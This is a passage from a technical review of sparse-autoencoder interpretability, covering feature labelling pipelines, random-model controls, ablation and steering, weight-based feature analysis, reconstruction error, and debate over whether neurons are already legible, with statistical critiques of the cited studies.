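| Transcript summaries | 90% | 86% | 3 of 14 | 1 of 6 | −17 points |

The experts liked the hypotheses from transcript summaries best, but most of those hypotheses made the volunteers' guesses worse. Yan and colleagues suggest that these hypotheses are hard to apply to a short passage because they concern whole games.

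The test also favours hypotheses that are easy to spot. The team took one passage from a place where the behaviour occurred and the other from a random place. If the hypothesis is that imperial titles increase, the late passage will usually contain a title, and anyone who trusts the hypothesis will answer correctly even if titles were just as common early on. When the team drew both passages at random, the language models' average gain for features fell only from 8 to 7 points. But the gain for transcript summaries was 8.3 points under both procedures, which is hard to reconcile with their low success rate in the table.

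Some of the published p-values do not fit the stated 50 pairs of passages either. One transcript-summary hypothesis improved accuracy by 26.7 points with p = 0.653, but a gain that large on 50 pairs would give a p-value below 0.1. The team may have tested these hypotheses on far fewer pairs, which would make a significant result less likely even for a good hypothesis.

The volunteers gave 277 answers across 18 hypotheses. If half were given without a hypothesis, as the design implies, each hypothesis had about eight answers, and its accuracy has a standard error of about 18 points, so the results for single hypotheses are mostly too noisy to rank. The largest gain in accuracy, from 48% to 100%, was for a hypothesis about dividing the map into spheres of influence. A hypothesis about foreign languages did badly, partly because several of its pairs contained no foreign text.

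Finally, the team added ten of the SAE hypotheses to the instructions of an untrained Qwen3 model playing France. Its average score rose from 38.20 to 43.65, with a reported t of 2.91 and p = 0.006. The standard deviations of 2.24 and 8.06 give that t with 20 games per condition, but the paper describes ten, which would give a t of 2.06 and a p slightly above 0.05. The control condition also had no added advice, so the gain could come from having any reasonable advice.

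### Agents that revise labels

Better labels would improve every later summary. *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (Marin-Llobet and Ferrando, 2026) introduces InterpAgent, a system of language-model agents that tests and rewrites feature labels. For each candidate label, it writes 12 passages that should activate the feature and 12 similar ones that should not, then runs them through the model being studied. It scores the label on seven measures and proposes a revision based on the weakest scores. If quite different labels score about equally well, it reports that the feature has several meanings.

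One feature in Gemma 2 was first labeled as being about knowledge and understanding in technology and troubleshooting. InterpAgent changed the label to informal French phrasing in similar contexts, a condition the first label had missed. For another feature, a label about code and equations and one about medical research remained close competitors, so the system flagged the feature as having more than one meaning.

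The overall results are less convincing. Each original label was ranked against four revisions, so if all five were equally good, a revision would rank first 80% of the time. Revisions ranked first about that often with Gemini 2.5 Pro (79% of 300 features) and Claude 4 Sonnet (83% of 60). With GPT-4o mini, they ranked first for only 64% of 1,600 features, so the original labels ranked first more often than chance would predict. A fairer test would compare the original with one final revision on new passages.

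Three of the seven measures are also questionable. The version of fuzzing used here marks one or two random tokens in a passage where the feature fires, and rewards the label if a language model accepts them as the cause. A precise label should usually lead to a "no", so this measure favours vague ones. The other two, a t-test and Cohen's $d$, both compare the same activations. With $n$ passages in each group,

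$$t=d\sqrt{n/2}$$

so they nearly always rank labels in the same order, and the separation of activations counts twice.

### Summaries of summaries

Grouping removes some labelling errors. If each of ten labels has an independent 20% chance of being wrong, the chance that most of them are wrong is only 0.6%, so a summary of the group will usually have the right subject. But errors with a common cause, such as the angle brackets, can make all ten labels wrong together. The next language model then receives ten labels that agree, and its output states the error with more confidence than any single label would justify.

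Instructions can also create patterns. The Diplomacy team asked in its prompts for 4 to 8 groups of features, and for 10 to 20 hypotheses from the transcripts. A language model will tend to supply that many whether the data contain two real patterns or fifty. The filter for interesting features adds another bias, because readers can't tell from a summary of the remaining features how common a behaviour is in the whole dictionary.

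Each round of summarising can also make a claim broader. Suppose a feature fires strongly on contract termination clauses and weakly on other kinds of ending. Its label might be "contract termination", which might become "contract law" in a group summary and "this layer represents legal reasoning" in the final report. No step contains an obvious mistake, but the last claim has little connection to the feature. The Diplomacy transcripts were cut even further, from about 1.8 million tokens per batch to 10,000, which left little room for exceptions and counts.

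A program should compute the counts, and the language model should only describe them. Every statement in a summary should include the identifiers of the features it is based on, as the Diplomacy team's grouping prompt requires. A person can then check a random sample of statements against the original passages, skipping the summaries in between.

### A model report

The following report describes an invented dictionary.

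| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Model and layer | Residual stream after layer 12 of 24, before chat training; 2,304 dimensions |
| Text sample | 10 million tokens from random documents in the Pile; 19% of tokens are code |
| SAE | TopK with 16,384 features and $k$ = 64; 2 billion training tokens; five seeds |
| Reconstruction | Explained variance 0.78 (0.779 to 0.782 across seeds); prediction loss rises from 2.90 to 3.01 |
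| Live features | 15,200 fire at least ten times, 760 fire one to nine times, 424 never fire |
| Labels | Written from 40 passages of all activation strengths; median detection score 0.76, against 0.51 for labels swapped at random |
| Legal features | About 392 (95% interval 321 to 561); the uncorrected count runs from 380 to 455 across seeds |
| Clustering rule | Phi over 256-token passages, ten nearest neighbours, Leiden at resolution 1; 310 groups of four or more |
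| Clustering baseline | Average phi within groups on new documents is 0.12, against 0.00 after shifting each feature's firings |
| Map | UMAP of decoder directions with cosine distance and 15 neighbours; keeps 31% of ten nearest neighbours |
| Unexplained | 4,100 live features (27%) have detection scores below 0.6; they contribute 35% of total activation |

The researchers corrected the entry for legal features by checking a language model's classifications. The model selected 410 features, and two people read all of them and accepted 303. They also read 500 of the other 14,790 live features and found three more legal ones, which implies that the model missed about 89 in total. The corrected estimate is therefore 392. Its interval is wide because the estimate of missed features is based on only three examples. The interval covers errors in classifying one dictionary, while the range across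 seeds shows how much the uncorrected count changes with retraining.

The report should also include examples drawn at random from several ranges of activation strength. The label "contract termination" might fit 19 of 20 passages from the strongest tenth of a feature's activations, 13 of 20 from the middle and 4 of 20 from the weakest. The weakly activating passages might mention a cancelled train or the end of a course. Someone who saw only the strongest passages would think the label was almost perfect.

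Unexplained features make up 27% of all features, and the 35% figure shows that they are more active than average. A report that gave only the 27% would make the unexplained part look smaller. The SAE also fails to capture 22% of the variance in the activations, which none of the labels, groups or maps describe.

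## Do the patterns belong to the model?

A model report describes an SAE dictionary, so every entry can be accurate and still reveal little about the model. A cluster of legal features might exist because the model handles law as a separate subject. It might also exist because legal documents share a vocabulary, SAE training favours narrow features, or the labelling model labels any formal prose "legal".

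### Four possible sources

| Source of the pattern | What it can produce | Control that exposes it |
|---|---|---|
| The model's learned computation | Features for protein kinase domains in ESM-2 | Randomise the model's weights and repeat the analysis: the pattern should vanish |
| The text | Features for wine and for French that fire together in French wine reviews | Repeat on text with a different mix, or run the same analysis on plain word counts |
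| The SAE's training | An "animal" feature that is silent on dogs | Change the SAE's design and seed, or fix its decoder directions at random |
| The labelling model | Labels about double angle brackets | Swap the labels at random, and use another labelling model and prompt |

Randomising the model's weights doesn't change the text, how the SAE is trained or the labelling model. A pattern that still appears after randomisation could come from any of these.

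Random dictionaries test whether an SAE's score depends on the directions it learned. Paulo and colleagues' SAE with random weights is an easy baseline to beat because its weights were not trained on the activations. In a frozen dictionary, only the encoder is trained, and the decoder directions keep their random starting values. If a frozen dictionary's labels scored as well as those of an ordinary SAE, the ordinary SAE's score would not be evidence that it had learned meaningful directions.

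The SAE's training matters because activations alone do not determine which concepts produced them. *A Unifying Framework for Unsupervised Concept Extraction* (Squires and Ravikumar, 2026) gives the example of a model that produces two activation patterns, $u$ and $v$, equally often. There could be two equally common concepts, each with its own pattern. Or concept $a$ could be present three-quarters of the time, producing $u$ in two-thirds of those cases and $v$ in the rest, while concept $b$ is present the remaining quarter of the time and always produces $v$. Both explanations fit the observed patterns perfectly, but when $v$ occurs, the concept is certain under the first and equally likely to be $a$ or $b$ under the second. More data would not distinguish them, so an extraction method must rely on built-in assumptions, such as those in an SAE's loss.

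### SAEs trained on random models

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, ran the untrained-model control on language models. They used five sizes of Pythia, from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and compared five versions of each:

| Version | What changed |
|---|---|
| Trained | Nothing |
| Re-randomised, including embeddings | Random numbers replaced every weight matrix, with the same mean and variance as the original |
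| Re-randomised, excluding embeddings | The same, but the matrices that turn tokens into vectors and back stayed as trained |
| Step 0 | The model's actual weights before its training began |
| Control | The trained model, with fresh random noise in place of each token's input vector |

In the control, the word "river" gets a different vector each time it occurs, so no feature can respond to it consistently.

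For each version, the team trained TopK SAEs on the residual stream at several layers, using 100 million tokens of web text. Each SAE had 64 times as many features as the residual stream has dimensions, with 32 active per token. Llama 3.1 70B labelled 100 random features per SAE and scored the labels by fuzzing and detection, using a version of Paulo and colleagues' pipeline.

On Pythia-6.9B, the fuzzing scores for the trained and randomised models overlapped, while the control's scores were close to chance. Detection scores were similar too. The SAEs also reconstructed the randomised models' activations about as well as the trained model's, and did much worse on the control. The re-randomised models resembled the trained model more closely than the step-0 model did, perhaps because re-randomising preserved the size of the trained weights.

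The scores did separate trained from random models somewhat better when the models were smallest, which fits Bricken and colleagues' earlier success in telling a trained one-layer model from a random one. The gap narrowed as the models got larger, but the dictionaries also grew, from about 33,000 features for the smallest model to 262,000 for the largest, so this comparison can't isolate the effect of model size.

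One standard measure is the change in prediction loss when reconstructions replace the activations. It is useless for this comparison because a random model predicts text so badly that the replacement makes no meaningful difference.

The main result held when the team trained some of the SAEs on a billion tokens, and when they varied the dictionary size and sparsity on Pythia-160M. A further check on Pythia-1B raises just as much doubt about label scores. SAEs with only twice as many features as dimensions, and four features active per token, reconstructed the activations much worse than the standard SAEs, but their labels scored about as well.

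### What separated trained from random

Heap and colleagues suspected that features of the random models were mostly detectors for single tokens. To test this, they took the strongest examples for each feature and computed the share $q_v$ of its total activation that fell on each token $v$. The entropy of these shares is

$$H=-\sum_v q_v\log_2 q_v$$

A feature that fires only on the token "tasks" has an entropy of 0, and one that spreads its activation evenly over eight tokens has an entropy of 3. Entropy rose with depth in the trained models, but it tended to be lower in the randomised models and did not rise in the same way.

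High entropy is better evidence of abstraction when the feature also matches its label. High entropy alone is not a sign of abstraction, because the control's features had it too and their labels explained almost nothing. In the randomised versions of Pythia-6.9B, the more tokens a feature responded to, the worse its label scored. The trained model had the same tendency in a weaker form, but some of its features responded to many tokens and still matched their labels.

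A feature can also have low entropy without being trivial. A feature that fires on "the" only in mathematical prose has an entropy of 0, even though it depends on context. A stricter test would measure how well the current token alone predicts whether the feature fires.

In one published example, a feature at layer 20 of a re-randomised model fires on "Stark" in "Starkville", "Stark Raving Solutions" and "Tony Stark", but its label describes nouns for people or entities that have authority over something. A language model sorting labels into categories would probably count this feature as one that represents meaning. A reader of those counts would not see that it detects a string of letters in a network that has learned nothing.

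Simon and Zou's control separated a trained protein model from a scrambled one because they matched features against concepts that can't be identified from a single token. A label score can be computed for any concept, including those that can be identified from a single token.

### Why a random network looks interpretable

The simplest explanation is that the structure is already in the text. Suppose that the input vectors are sparse mixtures of many properties, $x=Dz+\varepsilon$, where few entries of $z$ are above zero, the columns of $D$ are the properties' directions, and $\varepsilon$ is noise. Multiplying by any weight matrix $W$ gives

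$$Wx=(WD)\,z+W\varepsilon$$

The result is still a sparse mixture of the same properties, with new directions. An SAE can find those directions even if $W$ is random.

Random layers may also add sparsity. Heap and colleagues generated artificial data from 512 properties represented in 256 dimensions, with about five active at a time, and passed both this data and Gaussian noise through a small random network. SAEs could describe the structured data far more sparsely than the noise before the network, but the difference was much smaller afterwards. Word vectors also became easier to describe sparsely after a random network had processed them. Heap and colleagues leave open which explanation matters more in real transformers.

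They do not claim that SAEs find nothing beyond this in trained models, and they tested one family of models on one text collection. They also cite work on chess, where SAEs extracted much more meaningful structure from trained models than from random ones. This difference makes sense if useful chess concepts, such as a knight attacking two pieces at once, don't correspond to rare tokens the way many language concepts do.

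The forum thread *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE* draws on replies from interpretability researchers including Adam Karvonen and Sam Marks. One answer accepts the result but attributes part of it to the labelling pipeline. This is a fair defence of SAEs but not of most dictionary-wide summaries, which rely on such pipelines.

If 70% of a trained model's features and 65% of a random model's features pass a label test, passing the test is almost no evidence about whether a feature was learned. Subtracting the random model's rate doesn't give the share of learned features, because all of the trained model's features could be learned, not just 5%.

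### Activity and use

A feature may track something the trained model has learned without affecting the model's output. SAEs learn to reconstruct activations, which contain information that later layers never use.

F1, the "German text" feature from the Danube table, has the decoder direction $d$ = (1, 0, 0) and a value of 3.1 on "Die". If a later component reads the activation through a vector $r$, removing the feature changes what that component receives by $-3.1\,(r\cdot d)$. The change is −1.55 for $r$ = (0.5, 0, 0) and zero for $r$ = (0, 1, 0). If the change were zero for every later component, the model would make no use of the feature, even though the label would be right and the feature would fire reliably on German.

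Ablation tests for use by removing the feature's contribution while the model runs:

$$x' = x - f_i(x)\,d_i$$

The researcher then compares the model's output with and without the change. The formula leaves the SAE's reconstruction error in place. If the program instead feeds the model a reconstruction with one feature missing, it has to use the output from the full reconstruction as the baseline. Otherwise, the measured difference will include the SAE's errors as well as the feature's effect.

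A large effect from removing a feature means little without a comparison, because removing anything of that size may disturb the model. A good control removes another feature that fires at the same place with about the same strength. A small effect can also mislead. If either of two features is enough to produce an answer, only removing both will change it. Many dictionaries contain near-duplicate features, so researchers should also remove features in groups.

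Steering does the opposite by adding a multiple of $d_i$. Templeton and colleagues used it to get Claude to identify itself as the Golden Gate Bridge. In the philosophical study *Sparse Auto-Encoders and Holism about Large Language Models*, Grindrod (2026) points out that a noticeable effect usually requires activation levels the feature would never reach by itself, and that steering often breaks the model. Successful steering therefore shows what a direction can do when it is strongly amplified. Ablation on ordinary text is better evidence of what the feature normally does.

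Both tests take a lot of compute for a whole dictionary. Removing each of 16,384 features on 1,000 passages would take more than 16 million runs of the model.

### Reading roles from the weights

Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, avoid most of this work by computing what a feature is connected to. The calculation uses no text or labelling model, which rules out two of the four sources in the table. They applied it to SAEs for Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B, and checked samples of the results by ablation.

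For each feature, they multiply the encoder vector by the model's embedding matrix, which holds the input vector of every token. High values mark tokens that should activate the feature. They also apply the model's final normalisation to the decoder direction, then multiply it by the unembedding matrix to find the tokens the feature should promote.

A feature counts as semantic here if its ten highest-scoring tokens have similar spellings and similar vectors, and if its scores are concentrated on few tokens. This is narrower than the everyday meaning, so a feature for legal reasoning that slightly affects hundreds of different words would not count.

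On the output side, an average of 24% of features in Gemma 2 2B and 26% in Gemma 2 9B passed. These percentages depend on the cut-offs, which Liu and Deng set at the median of a layer two-thirds of the way through the model. At that layer, 12.5% of features would pass all three tests if the tests were independent, and 50% if every feature that passed one test passed the others. The change across layers is more informative than the averages. In both Gemma models, the share is high in the first layers, falls in the middle and rises again towards the end.

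Llama has a different pattern. Almost no early features have coherent output tokens, but over half do in the final layer. The share with coherent input tokens starts very high and becomes negligible after the first third of the model. Liu and Deng attribute the difference to Gemma using the same matrix for input and output tokens, while Llama uses two separate ones. Anyone who ranked Llama's early features by their effects on output tokens, for example by skewness, would find little and might wrongly conclude that those features were meaningless.

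These curves kept a similar shape when the team moved the cut-offs from the median to other points between the 40th and 60th percentiles. To check the predictions, the team removed 100 semantic features per layer, each on the passage that activated it most. The score of the feature's main token changed by a median of 0.8 to 7.1, depending on the layer. For comparison features of similar size that fired at the same position, the median was 0.02 to 0.13. So the weights predict a real effect, at least where the feature is strongest. The comparison features might still matter in other ways, such as through attention.

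Attention heads are the parts of a model that move information between tokens. Each head computes a query and a key for every token, and a closer match between one token's query and another's key lets more information pass. Liu and Deng feed each decoder direction into the next layer's heads as if it were a token, and score every pair of features:

$$s_{ij}=\frac{q_i\cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d_{\text{head}}}}$$

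Here $q_i$ is the query that feature $i$ would produce, $k_j$ is the key that feature $j$ would produce, and $d_{\text{head}}$ is the number of dimensions in each. They then calculate how each feature would divide its attention among all the others. A feature is a query specialist if, in at least one head, more than 95% of its attention goes to ten or fewer features. It is a key hub if the ten features that attend to it most give it more than 25% of their attention on average.

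Real attention is divided among the tokens of a text, each with dozens of active features. The setting is therefore artificial, which makes the ablation check important. By the median in each setting, removing a query specialist changed attention in the predicted head at least 43 times as much as removing a matched feature. For key hubs, the ratio was between 9 and 37.

In the Gemma models, the number of specialists rises and falls every two layers, matching the layers' alternation between attention to nearby text and attention to all of the text. Llama's layers don't alternate this way, and its number of specialists doesn't show this pattern. Liu and Deng take this as a sign that SAE features inherit the model's architecture. But the calculation uses the attention weights themselves, so those weights could produce the pattern whatever directions are used. Running random directions through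 the same formula would show whether they do.

In Gemma, features without coherent tokens tend to have stronger links to attention, although the two groups overlap considerably. In Llama's early layers, features that detect input tokens can have the stronger links. A summary based only on labels would miss these roles. If a summary uses only weights, features that never fire are treated like any others unless someone removes them first.

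### What the reconstruction leaves out

Every statistic, label and cluster describes the SAE's reconstruction $\hat x$. The model's actual activation is

$$x=\hat x+e$$

and the error $e$ belongs to no feature. It may contain noise, but it may also contain whole concepts for which the dictionary has no feature.

A dictionary can have high explained variance and still miss concepts in the model's activations. If a concept adds a vector of length $m$ on a share $p$ of tokens, and no feature captures any of it, the average squared error rises by about $p\,m^2$. Suppose the concept occurs once in 100,000 tokens and its $m^2$ equals the entire variance of the activations. Missing it would lower explained variance by 0.00001. A dictionary could omit thousands of concepts this rare and still have high explained variance. Some of them might matter a lot, such as one that is active only when a user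 asks for something dangerous.

Reconstruction error matters most for claims that a concept is absent. When an SAE has no feature for medical dosage, the layer may still represent it, because the information could be in the error $e$ rather than the reconstruction $\hat x$. A researcher can check by training a probe on the errors alone. If the probe detects dosages in held-out text, the model represents them and the SAE missed them.

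The error $e$ can also look negligible or serious depending on the scale. The Gemma dictionary described earlier recovers 99% of the prediction loss on Neuronpedia's scale. For GPT-4, Gao and colleagues used a different scale, the computing power needed to train a model with the same loss. Arthur Conmy, who co-wrote *Gemma Scope 2*, also describes this scale in a forum comment. If loss fell with computing power $C$ in proportion to $C^{-0.05}$, the Gemma dictionary's rise in loss from 2.94 to 3.05 would be equivalent to losing about half of the training compute.

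Claflin argues in *Feature Integration Spaces* that better SAEs of the usual kind won't close the gap. On this view, a network encodes both which features are present and how they combine, but an SAE's simple sum captures only which are present. Chris Olah of Anthropic, quoted in *The Beauty of Something Grown*, worries more broadly that much of a neural network may be "effectively unobservable dark matter".

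### Discovery or control

Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025) argue in *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknown Concepts, Not to Act on Known Concepts* that SAEs are a poor choice for detecting or changing a known concept, but remain useful for finding concepts nobody had thought to look for. They think much of the disappointment with SAEs comes from using them on known concepts.

Someone who knows the concept can train a probe on labelled examples of it, whereas an SAE feature comes from a fixed list that training produced for another purpose. In Boltz-1, for example, a probe detected strands far better than the best single feature. Liu and Deng cite a benchmark in which even simple baselines outperformed SAEs at steering. *God Help Us, Let's Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques*, an outside commentator's guide to the field, reaches the same conclusion about practical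 uses such as lie detection.

A probe can't find a concept that nobody has named, because it needs examples of that concept. An SAE can produce thousands of candidates, and a bad one wastes only the time spent rejecting it. Researchers found the duplicate diary entries in the Diplomacy games and the rewarded unsafe answers in Dolci this way.

The Diplomacy study used a Gemma SAE to analyze transcripts that a different model had written, so it didn't matter whether the patterns belonged to Gemma. A feature that fires consistently on duplicate messages is useful there even if Gemma doesn't use it. The fair baseline for such work is a method that finds patterns in text without an SAE, such as word counts.

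Discovering patterns in the model itself is more demanding, because a candidate pattern still has to pass an untrained-model control and a causal test before anyone attributes it to the model. A method can also find many real, surprising patterns and still miss most of those present, so its success doesn't justify counting the model's patterns or claiming that one is absent.

### If neurons are already legible

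Nick Cammarata, a researcher at Goodfire, argues in his essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (15 October 2026) that large models may not need untangling. He claims that most neurons have one central concept, sometimes with offshoots, in passages that the blog thezvi quotes at length. He helped establish the opposite view, that networks pack unrelated concepts into the same neurons, but now thinks the field misread its evidence.

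Cammarata's best-known example is a neuron in the image model InceptionV1 that fires for cat faces and the fronts of cars. He thinks it detects V shapes. According to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher*, fox faces and flames that form a V also activate the neuron, and rounded shapes have the opposite effect. Other neurons seem to have come to respond to more things during training. One first responded to the letters "iy", then extended to "diy" and later to "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". He calls this recursive generalisation.

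The main evidence for language models is a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B. Cammarata estimates that about 90% of neuron poles have one main job, 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% are not yet understood. A pole appears to be the positive or negative side of a neuron's range. If so, a neuron that responded to law when positive and to cooking when negative could count as two clean poles, even though the neuron as a whole is mixed.

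His team at OpenAI had interpreted only 1.7% of the neurons in GPT-2 XL in 2023. He now finds one main meaning for about 70% of a random sample of 500, according to Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all*. The 70% figure has a sampling error of only about two percentage points, but the two percentages measure different things. Chan's *Superposition is not "just" neuron polysemanticity* (2024) reports that the earlier work counted a neuron as interpreted only if GPT-4's short explanation captured more than half of the variance in its activation, and 5,203 of about 307,000 neurons passed. A neuron can have one main meaning and still fail that test if its weaker activations are unpredictable.

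Researchers who work on SAEs were less impressed than many others. Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability at Google DeepMind, called the work interesting but "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability". He thinks the essay's definition of a single meaning is too loose and that several of its examples still seem to mix meanings. He also doubts that anyone could be sure of having fully explained a neuron, since it may do something different in combination with others. A post quoted by thezvi lists Leo Gao, who led OpenAI's work on SAEs for GPT-4, among those who thought the essay was merely fine.

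Some earlier results also count against the claim, at least for smaller models. Bricken and colleagues' blind scoring rated features as far more interpretable than neurons, and Simon and Zou matched far fewer neurons than features to biological concepts. Cammarata expects neurons in small models to be harder to interpret, because he thinks larger models learn narrower ones. But *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) studies the same model that contains the cat and car neuron. Its SAEs revealed curve detectors that were not apparent from single neurons and filled gaps in the known set. Even if every neuron in a model were interpretable, a list of them might not cover everything the model represents.

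If Cammarata is right, analysts could apply most of the methods described here directly to neurons, and several problems would disappear. A model's neurons don't depend on an SAE's seed or size. No sparsity penalty stops a general neuron from firing when a more specific one does, and a complete list of neuron activations has no reconstruction error. These advantages are limited to the MLP, because the residual stream has no neurons of its own. Summaries of the residual stream would still need directions from another source.

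Firing rates would still depend on the text, and a legible neuron could still have no effect on later layers. Cammarata himself expects a broad concept like "deception" to turn out to be many smaller parts, which would need to be grouped.

The labelling model would matter even more, because a model that can find the one idea behind cats, cars and flames can also link examples that have nothing in common. The audit therefore needs a null baseline. One version would mix the strongest examples from two unrelated neurons and use the same tools to look for the main job of this invented neuron. If they found one in 5% of such cases, the 90% figure would be impressive, but if they found one in 60%, much of that figure could come from the tools. Running the same audit on a randomised Qwen3-32B would show how many clean neurons a model has before training.
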